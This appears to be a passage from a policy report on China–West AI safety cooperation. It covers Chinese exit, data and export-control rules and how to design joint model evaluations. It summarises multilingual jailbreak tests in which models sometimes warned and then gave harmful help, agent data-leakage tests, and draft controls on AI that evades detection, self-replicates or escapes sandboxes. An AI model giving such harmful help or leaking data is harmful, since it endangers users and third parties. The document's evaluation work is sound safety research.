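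Order No. 841 added a legal ground for stopping Chinese citizens from leaving the country. Government departments, including the commerce ministry, may now do so if a person has broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The authorities must give the reasons in writing and explain how to appeal, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. The official English summary, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), says only that the regulation "refines restrictive measures", so a host who relied on it would miss the new ground.

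Song and Guan stress that the order creates no general approval requirement and that the authorities may not ban someone from leaving merely because of their job or employer. This is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's account of officials listing people because their work is important. The two systems are probably separate. The grounds for an exit ban are published, while officials seem to impose the approval requirement through private instructions. A researcher who has broken no rule may therefore still need permission, and a lawyer can't tell from the order whether they will get it.

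These limits have not ended contact. Chinese scientists took part in the dialogue in London and the research exchange in Singapore in 2026. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a delegation from Concordia AI visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco in October to brief technical staff. People who build frontier models are probably the most likely to have trouble getting permission. A host can prepare for this by inviting two members of the same team. Meeting online or outside the United States may also help, and it avoids American visa problems, but information that the speaker may not take abroad is no safer to share in a call.

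### Data, espionage and foreign non-profits

China's Data Security Law, in force since 2021, sorts data by the harm that a leak could cause. The most sensitive category, "core data", concerns matters such as national security and the foundations of the economy. Before an institution can send data in the next category, "important data", abroad, it must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

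Under rules from March 2024, data from academic cooperation is exempt from the assessment if it contains no personal information or important data. An institution also need not submit data for assessment as "important" unless a regulator has told it, or announced publicly, that the data belongs in that category. Most sets of test questions should therefore be able to leave China without an assessment. Real users' conversations with a chatbot, unlike invented ones, contain personal information, which has its own export rules, though these are lighter for small amounts.

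Chinese rules from 2021 complicate joint cyber evaluations because they forbid sharing undisclosed software flaws with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. If a model in a joint test found a real flaw in a Chinese router, the Shanghai team could tell the manufacturer but not its partners in London. Joint tests should therefore use simulated networks in which the evaluators have planted the flaws themselves.

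The counter-espionage law is less precise. Before its 2023 revision, it mainly covered state secrets and intelligence. It now also covers other documents, data and materials "related to national security and interests", a phrase it does not define. Stealing, buying or illegally supplying such material for any foreign organisation, not just a spy agency, can count as espionage. State security officers may inspect the devices of people they suspect.

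An open paper on chatbot honesty is unlikely to lead to prosecution. But some foreign AI safety institutes, including the French one, have links to their countries' security agencies, and a Chinese researcher has good reason to hesitate before sending them unpublished findings about weaknesses in Chinese systems. The threat of prosecution may do more than actual prosecutions to make researchers less candid, because they can't tell where the legal limit is and will tend to stay well away from it. If the Chinese university approves a written list of what the partners will exchange, its staff have some protection.

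A law in force since 2017 puts the police in charge of foreign non-profits, including foundations and think tanks. These groups must either register an office, with an approved Chinese body as its supervisor, or work through a Chinese partner that files each temporary activity with the police. Each activity may last up to a year. Chinese institutions may not accept money for activities in China from a foreign non-profit that has done neither.

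The same law exempts exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities, and between research institutions in science and engineering, which are covered by other state rules. A joint experiment by Cambridge and Tsinghua would normally fall under this exemption. A Californian foundation that paid for a workshop in Beijing probably would not. The law is aimed at non-governmental organisations, not government bodies such as the British and Singaporean institutes, but it could apply to a charity that ran a meeting for them. Organisers should settle which institution signs and which one pays before they announce an event.

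Some projects may also need an ethics review. The industry ministry and nine other bodies issued final rules on the ethics of AI research in April 2026, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). A study of whether a chatbot can manipulate volunteers is much more likely to need one than a set of test questions for a model.

### The AI export controls of October 2026

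China has long kept a catalogue of technologies that exporters may not send abroad or may send only with a licence. On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*. The firm still described the revised catalogue as a draft on November 17, two days after the deadline for comments.

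A registration requirement took effect immediately and lasts until the final catalogue comes into force. Exporters must register exports of any of the 40 technologies with the commerce ministry beforehand, including transfers that have started but not finished. The requirement covers selling a technology abroad, licensing it for foreign use and letting a foreigner take control of its owner, and the ministry can add other cases. Exporters must state on the form who will receive the technology and for what use. No earlier revision of the catalogue came with such a register, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

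For frontier models, the proposed licence requirement would cover the weights, source code, important intermediate versions and training methods. It would apply to a model that meets any one of three tests:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it. As of October 20, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached this level, and the largest had used about a fifth as much.
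- It has at least two trillion parameters, or individual weights. Four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as overall performance, usage, training efficiency or safety.

The third test could discourage developers from taking part in safety evaluations. The draft refers to rankings by "mainstream" testing organisations but does not name them. If rankings from Concordia's risk monitor or Shanghai AI Laboratory's OpenCompass counted, a good safety score could help bring a model under export control.

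Two other categories in the draft overlap with safety research. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the first is a ban on exporting AI that writes malicious code and evades detection, if it meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, also puts self-replication and escaping from sandboxes (closed test environments) in this category. An unpublished agent that reliably copies itself might count as an export of the technology, though a paper on self-copying, such as Fudan's, does not. The second category is AI that finds software flaws, which would need a licence if it met the draft's thresholds.

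The published summaries of the draft do not list evaluation tools or test data as separate categories. The table shows how the proposed rules would probably apply to what a joint project might send abroad.

| Item | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| Weights that anyone can already download | Not covered |
| Unreleased weights of a model that meets one of the three tests | Licence needed; the duty to register may already apply |
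| Published benchmarks and scoring code, such as DeepSafe | Not covered |
| Unpublished questions on a harmless subject | Probably not covered, though data and secrecy rules still apply |
| A cyber test that includes a working attack agent | Could need a licence or be banned, depending on the agent's abilities and targets |
| A tool that detects AI-generated content | Could need a licence or be banned if it is very accurate |

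A model can also be subject to export controls because of its training data. The draft would ban exports of models trained on core data and require licences for models trained on important data, even if none of the data left China. An exception applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the total and the developer meets several safety conditions. A foreign institute that receives weights from a Chinese laboratory can't check this itself, so it should ask the laboratory for a written statement.

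The commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain free to export. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the rules would not cover research already in the public domain. The ministry has also proposed "automatic licences" for open-source releases and cross-border joint research, which could make ordinary projects fairly simple. The title of Concordia AI's October 29 newsletter called the controls "not the end of open weight".

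But the automatic licences are only a proposal. The delay may be a few days if a laboratory only has to notify the ministry, but a project could miss its dates if officials can hold an application while they ask other departments. Akin considers the list of technologies unsettled, along with the activities that exporters must register. Until both are settled, a Chinese partner should ask its local commerce office about any unpublished code or weights, and keep a record of the answer.

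### Why so few candidates are independent non-profits

To register, a Chinese non-profit generally needs a government body or a government-authorised organisation to supervise it. The supervisor takes responsibility for the group's conduct and gains little in return, so few officials would volunteer to supervise a group that studies whether the country's leading companies are building something dangerous.

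Money is the other difficulty. China lacks private giving, and its law on overseas non-profits makes it hard for foreign foundations to make up for that. Researchers also have strong reasons to stay at a university, which offers a secure post, students and computing power. A group can register as a company instead, and Concordia AI describes itself as a social enterprise. A company probably needs fewer internal approvals for a trip than a university team does, but it has no supervisor to defend it if officials object to its work.

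This explains why most candidates for a joint project are universities or state laboratories. Relying on them helps continuity, since Tsinghua, for example, will still exist if a professor leaves or a donor withdraws. But an instruction from higher authorities can stop every project at an institution at once, and no independent Chinese group is large enough to take over the work.

### Encouragement and control at the same time

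The Chinese state has encouraged safety research. AI Safety in China reported that the Cybersecurity Law, as revised in October 2025, commits the government to supporting AI research and improving risk monitoring and evaluation. CnAISDA has government backing, and China agreed in September 2026 to an official AI dialogue with the United States. The commerce ministry justified even the export proposal on safety grounds, saying that it wanted to prevent misuse, keep AI under human control and promote international governance.

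Over the same period, the government has tightened its control of people and technology. In July 2026, officials discussed making leaks of Chinese companies' AI technology an offence under the National Security Law, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). They seem to have become more concerned because of Meta's failed $2 billion acquisition of Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore. Beijing ordered Meta to undo the deal, and the Financial Times reported that two of Manus's founders could not leave China during the investigation.

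Officials' attitudes to AI safety also change with the political mood. When American AI executives called for slower development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). The same month, Xi said in Washington that AI must stay under human control. A professor who applies to attend a workshop on "testing methods for AI agents" is more likely to get permission than one who applies to discuss a pause in AI development, even if the two programmes are nearly the same.

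The evidence of control is stronger than the evidence of encouragement, because much of it consists of enforceable rules, while most of the encouragement consists of general commitments. The two are compatible, since the government appears to want safety exchange to go through institutions it can supervise, and to keep valuable engineers and unreleased technology in China. None of the reports on travel limits describes an official stopping someone from travelling because of safety research. The limits are mostly a response to fears of losing technology and talent to American companies.

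A harmless benchmark has a good chance of approval if the partner is a university and both sides will publish the work. Approval could take a long time for a project that needs an unreleased Chinese model or a working cyberattack agent, even if the leaders of both countries have praised cooperation. Asia Society argues that without agencies able to authorise the follow-up, leaders' support creates "a channel rather than a process". A Chinese laboratory may have to ask its university, the internet regulator and the commerce ministry separately for permission, and any of them can delay the work by not answering.

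## Choosing and running a joint project

Even a harmless test that every authority would approve should answer a useful question. According to UK AISI's summary, the French institute advises evaluators with few resources to ask first who will use the result and which result would change what they do next. If no score could change anyone's plans, the partners should look for another subject.

### Subjects that rivals can share

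In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues propose four questions to ask about any joint work:

- Could it make AI systems everywhere more capable, including in harmful ways?
- Could it help a rival catch up or pull ahead?
- Would the partners have to reveal other secrets, such as how a country's digital infrastructure works?
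- Would it give a malicious partner a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software?

They apply these questions to four research areas. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Protocols are written procedures, such as common rules for reporting incidents. Infrastructure includes shared computers and testing software, and evaluations include joint tests and the methods behind them.

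| Area | Raises capabilities everywhere | Helps a rival | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

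Bucknall and colleagues favour verification and protocols, but they don't think rivals must avoid the other two areas. Protocols do best because they mostly consist of what everyone already knows. For verification, the precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so each side knew in advance how much the other would see.

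The ratings are the authors' judgements and cover only risk. The authors left the benefits of each area for later research. This omission matters most for protocols, because a project that exchanges only common knowledge is safe but may teach nobody anything.

The ratings also hide large differences within each area. Checking how much computing power went into training a model belongs to a favoured area, and it would not improve anyone's models. But a check that resists cheating may require detailed knowledge of the chips, and inspectors in a data centre could see its security systems, as Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge. China has another reason to refuse. Practitioners at the 2026 World AI Conference said that Chinese developers still train frontier models largely on advanced foreign chips, which they reach through partners abroad (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from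 WAIC 2026*, 2026). Few Chinese laboratories would volunteer for a check that showed which chips they had used, and where, because it could help American officials close that route.

One project in a disfavoured area would test whether an open-weight model refuses harmful requests as reliably in Chinese as in English. Evaluations rate worse than verification mainly because some of them need expert knowledge of weapons or hacking, or methods for drawing out a model's full abilities. This test needs neither. Neither team has to give the other special access to the model, and the partners can use published requests. They might discover a trick that defeats the model's safeguards, but they can agree beforehand to withhold it. The risk is close to minimal on all four questions, and Bucknall and colleagues themselves think global cooperation could be especially useful for multilingual testing.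 The four questions are therefore a better guide to a particular project than the rating of its area.

Political considerations favour a different choice. Because Chinese regulators still focus on controlling content, Graylin and colleagues expect proposals about loss of control to gain little support. They see better prospects for work against criminals who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. But joint tests on those subjects could most easily expose secrets. A refusal test partly solves this problem, because the partners can measure whether a model refuses to help an attacker without writing down anything an attacker could use.

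### How the Network's members test together

In a pilot exercise in 2024, the Network's members used testing tools from two of their own institutes, the United Kingdom's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. Every member except the United States then took part in a second exercise, which tested whether models' safeguards work equally well in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes this second exercise.

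The members translated more than 6,000 prompts about jailbreaks, privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime. They gave the prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems. An AI judge graded the answers, and human annotators at the institutes checked its grades.

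The annotators accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English. The models did worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. Vij and colleagues call the results indicative because they come from a single run per language and few annotators.

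The disagreements between graders are more useful to anyone planning a joint test. The AI judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. Most often, the model had opened with a warning and then given harmful help, and the judge had accepted the answer because of the warning. The annotators also disagreed with each other. When a model accidentally repeated a password from the prompt, the Chinese-language annotator counted it as a successful attack, but the English-language annotator did not.

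Translation and local law caused other problems. The Canadian team found that machine translation into Cantonese kept switching to Mandarin. One request was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the copyright had expired in Canada, so the model had no reason to refuse. No institution from mainland China took part, although Mandarin was one of the languages. A Chinese partner could supply annotators who know mainland usage and law, but the partners would first have to agree whose law to apply when judging whether a request is harmful.

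The members published their third exercise, on AI agents, in July 2025. The United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan led it, and it covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Australian Department of Industry, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). Members divided up the work, and the EU's AI Office was one of the three that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025).

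### Same tasks, different scores

Singapore and South Korea followed up one finding of that exercise, that agents can mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them. For the study, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), each country's institute designed six everyday office tasks. In one, an agent arranges a meeting with another company and sends round a summary of the last meeting. The notes from that meeting also mention that the user's company may sue the other company, which the agent should tell only the user's colleagues.

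Both institutes gave all 12 tasks to the same three models, ten times each. They used the same AI judge and scoring criteria, but each built its own testing software. The table shows how often a model both completed a task correctly and handled the data safely.

| Model and tasks | Singapore's runs | South Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, Singapore's tasks | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Model B, Singapore's tasks | 58.3% | 35.0% |
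| Model C, Singapore's tasks | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Model A, Korea's tasks | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Model B, Korea's tasks | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Model C, Korea's tasks | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two scores are within five percentage points of each other. The exception is Model B on Singapore's tasks, where they are 23 points apart. Almost all of its runs on those tasks were fully safe in both countries, so the gap comes from how often it completed the tasks correctly.

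Baek and colleagues treat such gaps as evidence that results are hard to reproduce even when teams try to align their methods. They can't tell which difference caused the gap, because the two set-ups differed in several ways. South Korea connected agents to some live services that Singapore simulated. An AI model played the human user in both countries, but in Singapore it talked to the agent directly, while in South Korea the agent had to call it as a tool. The two countries also set different limits on run length.

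How a team treats unfinished runs can also change a score. Singapore dropped 17 runs of the Korean tasks that had reached its limit, while South Korea dropped none. Model C completed 65.4% of Singapore's remaining runs fully correctly, against 50.0% of South Korea's. If Singapore had counted its dropped runs as failures, its figure would have been 56.7%, and the gap would have shrunk by more than half.

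A model can look safe because it is incompetent. An agent that never sends an e-mail can't leak anything in it, so the institutes marked a safety criterion "not applicable" if the agent never reached the relevant step. In one run, an agent read only the titles of some software reports whose text contained secrets. The AI judge rated this safe, but the human reviewer thought the run had not tested the agent's safety. A joint project therefore needs a rule for scoring such cases before anyone sees the results.

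### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of consensus on evaluations, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should:

- decide what they are testing for before they design the test
- report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work
- choose settings that suit the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its ordinary performance
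- check for faults, for example by reading transcripts
- describe each evaluation separately
- state the main findings in terms that policymakers can understand
- say how uncertain the results are, and make tests resemble real use
- consider different languages and cultures

Members left five questions open: whether every evaluation needs a risk model (a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm), what to test first, what information to share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems. Some members have since published their own answers, but the partners in a project with a Chinese laboratory can't wait for full agreement. They have to decide for themselves at least what information to share and how to test whole systems.

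NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus on automated evaluations preliminary and describes American participation in the Network as a way to reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". A Chinese laboratory can follow all eight consensus points without accepting that aim, but its superiors may be wary of a project described as applying the Network's consensus. The partners could instead write the practices they need into their own protocol.

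### A worked example: 368 refusals against 352

In an invented example, a team in London and a team in Shanghai give the same open-weight model the same 400 harmful requests, London in English and Shanghai in Chinese. The model refuses 368 (92%) in London and 352 (88%) in Shanghai. The teams want to know whether the gap of four percentage points is real or just chance.

Suppose they treat the results as two independent samples. Together, the model refused 720 of 800 requests, or 90%. The usual test divides the gap by the amount of variation that chance would produce:

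z = (0.92 − 0.88) / √(0.90 × 0.10 × (1/400 + 1/400)) ≈ 1.9

By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when z is above 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. The teams' z would be just below 1.96, so they might conclude that their results agree.

But the samples are not independent, since both teams used the same requests. They can match each London answer with the Shanghai answer to the same request:

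| | Refused in Shanghai | Answered in Shanghai | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused in London | 342 | 26 | 368 |
| Answered in London | 10 | 22 | 32 |
| Total | 352 | 48 | 400 |

The two teams got the same outcome for 364 requests. Those requests can't show which set-up produces more refusals, so the paired test, known as McNemar's test, uses only the other 36. If the set-ups were equivalent, each disagreement would be like the toss of a fair coin, and about 18 would go each way. Chance would typically make the difference between the two counts about √36, or 6. The real difference is 26 − 10 = 16:

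z = 16 / √36 ≈ 2.7

Chance would produce a split this uneven only about once in a hundred times, so the teams should look for a cause.

Pairing reveals the difference because it removes the variation between requests. Almost any model refuses the most blatant requests, while others are borderline. The independent test has to allow for the possibility that London drew more of the blatant ones, but here both teams had the same list. Pairing also narrows the range of plausible gaps from roughly 0–8 percentage points to 1–7.

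The result does not show that a gap of four points matters in practice, or which team is right. It also depends on the requests being independent. If ten of the 26 were the same question in slightly different words, the evidence would be weaker than it looks. The teams can compare answers this way only if both keep a record for every request, so they should agree to exchange those records as well as the totals.

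### Finding the cause

The gap could come from the graders, the settings or the translation. The graders are the easiest to check first, because the teams can use answers they already have. Each team's grader marks all 800 answers without knowing which team produced them. If London's grader finds 368 refusals in London's answers and 365 in Shanghai's, the graders would account for 13 of the 16 missing refusals. Shanghai's grader might, for example, not have counted a polite suggestion to do something else as a refusal. Vij and colleagues found that models seldom refused bluntly in several languages, including Japanese and Korean. Their AI judge disagreed with people on one Mandarin answer in ten, and that much disagreement could easily create a four-point gap by itself.

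If the gap remains, the teams compare the exact version of the model, any standing instructions, the maximum length of an answer and the "temperature", which controls how random the model's choice of words is. They should also compare chips and software, because tiny differences in arithmetic can occasionally change an answer. Both teams should then rerun all 400 English requests with the same agreed settings. If they reran only the 36 disputed requests, the gap would probably shrink by chance alone.

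If the teams' English results now match but the Chinese results still differ from them, the likely cause is the translation, though the model may really be less safe in Chinese. To check the translation, someone who has not seen the English requests can translate the Chinese ones back, and the teams can look for requests that became vaguer or milder, or that now ask for something legal. The teams then correct those requests and run them again in Chinese. If a gap remains, it is a finding about the model, and the teams should report it to the developer.

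The causes can also combine. A grader may work well in English and badly in Chinese, so the teams should change one thing at a time and record the score after each change. Singapore and South Korea deliberately kept their different set-ups, which showed how much results can differ but made the reasons harder to find. In a first project with a Chinese centre, the teams would learn more by starting with identical set-ups and then varying them.

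### Terms to settle beforehand

Most of these terms need only a sentence or two in the agreement, but they are much harder to settle after an awkward result.

- Test data. The partners list every file that each side will send, who may see it and when they will delete or publish it. Using requests that are already public avoids most problems with export rules.
- Publication. The partners fix the length of the comment period, say 30 days, and decide whether to name the models. They also promise to publish even if the results are dull or embarrassing.
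- Named authors. The people who did the work sign it. Baek and colleagues are four researchers from each institute and state that all eight contributed equally.
- Dangerous findings. If the teams find a working jailbreak or something worse, they stop that part of the test and tell the model's developer before anyone else. The agreement should name one person on each side who can make that decision within a day, and it must respect Chinese limits on sharing software flaws.
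- Computing. Each side normally uses its own machines. Bucknall and colleagues see a moderate risk in shared computers because a partner could use them for something else.
- Withdrawal. If one side leaves, the other may still publish its own results and describe the common method.

### Scarce computing in China

American export controls limit Chinese access to the best AI chips. People at the Shanghai conference told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading ones, and that engineers lose time adapting models to them. Several argued that the controls also harm safety, because a laboratory short of computing power will test less thoroughly. They said Washington would let China have more chips if it cared about safety.

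The argument is plausible, since a laboratory that has to choose between training its next model and testing the current one will often choose training. But the people who make this argument would benefit from more chips, and Graylin and colleagues give no example of a laboratory skipping a test for lack of them. They also report that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as complying with rules rather than as a research priority. Such developers might well spend extra computing power on bigger models.

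The shortage of computing power is a weak reason to avoid a joint test, because most tests need little of it. South Korea's 360 agent runs would have taken no more than about 54 hours one after another, based on the longest average times that Baek and colleagues report. Those runs used models on other companies' computers. A Chinese team testing an open-weight model would have to run it itself, but 400 short requests to a medium-sized model should need only one well-equipped server. The shortage matters more for long agent tasks on the largest models. For those tasks, the partners could test a sample first and expand only if the results differ.

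### Calls for mutual recognition

Under mutual recognition, one side accepts the other's test results without repeating the tests. A developer could then test a model once and use the result in several countries. Zhou Bowen called at TC260 for work on this. A few months later, participants in CnAISDA's closed-door meeting of July 2026 discussed mutual recognition of standards, the Institute for AI International Governance reported.

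Graylin and colleagues found more support for the idea at the Shanghai conference. Several people they spoke to suggested an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Speakers at one session argued that countries don't need the same laws if they share definitions, test suites and ways of reporting incidents. Their precedent was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed how to behave near each other while remaining adversaries. But many Chinese participants doubted that the United States would keep an agreement.

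Foreign governments have their own doubts. A Chinese safety test may include political content, so a country that accepted the overall result could end up endorsing censorship. It is also unclear whose results the country would be accepting. Graylin and colleagues point out that Shanghai AI Laboratory might have to judge its competitors' models, and they found little public evidence that it can require Chinese companies to submit models for testing before release.

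The Singapore–Korea results are a more basic obstacle. Two friendly institutes used the same tasks, models and judge, and one pair of scores still differed by 23 points. If South Korea had accepted Singapore's score for Model B, it would have thought the model much more dependable than its own test suggested. It is therefore too early for China and the Network's members to recognise each other's whole safety certificates.

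In a narrower form that could start sooner, one institute could accept another's records of what a model did, grade them itself and repeat a random tenth of the tests. The institute would avoid most of the work without having to trust the other side's definition of "safe". If the repeated results matched over several projects, the institutes could reduce the checks for that test. Only governments can make such results count for regulation, and they would need evidence that laboratories can gather.

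### Telling failure from success

A failing project can look busy for years, and the clearest warning is a series of well-attended meetings that produce no data. The Institute for AI International Governance's official account of CnAISDA's July meeting mentions no joint test or plan for one, which is normal for a single evening. If a second and third meeting also end without a protocol or an exchange of results, the organisers should stop or choose a different topic.

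Anonymised findings are harder to judge, because foreign institutes publish them too. Vij and colleagues name their two models but don't reveal which was Model A, while Baek and colleagues don't name their models. Anonymity is a sign of failure if the partners hide the names from each other, or if nobody outside the project can check any of the results. CAICT's habit of withholding names should be judged by the same test as Singapore's.

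A project is also in trouble when officials replace the scientists. The partners can check for this by comparing who attends each meeting with the authors named in the agreement. An extra official may only mean that officials now consider the work important. But if the people who ran the tests stop coming, nobody in the room can explain a strange score, and the talks will shift to subjects such as export controls.

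The first sign of success is a published protocol that a third team can follow without asking for help. The multilingual exercise came close, since the members put its prompts and metrics in a public software repository. The second sign is that each side repeats part of the other's work and either gets the same answer or finds out why it can't. Results that differ slightly for reasons both teams can explain are more useful than a perfect match nobody has checked.

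The strongest sign of success is that people outside the project use the method. The Network could adopt it in its guidance on testing agents, or TC260 could include it in a Chinese standard, since agent safety is among the committee's priorities for 2026. Standards take years to develop, so a project of a few months can't guarantee either outcome. The two teams can aim to put both their names on one protocol and one set of results, and to send them to the people who draft the standards on each side.
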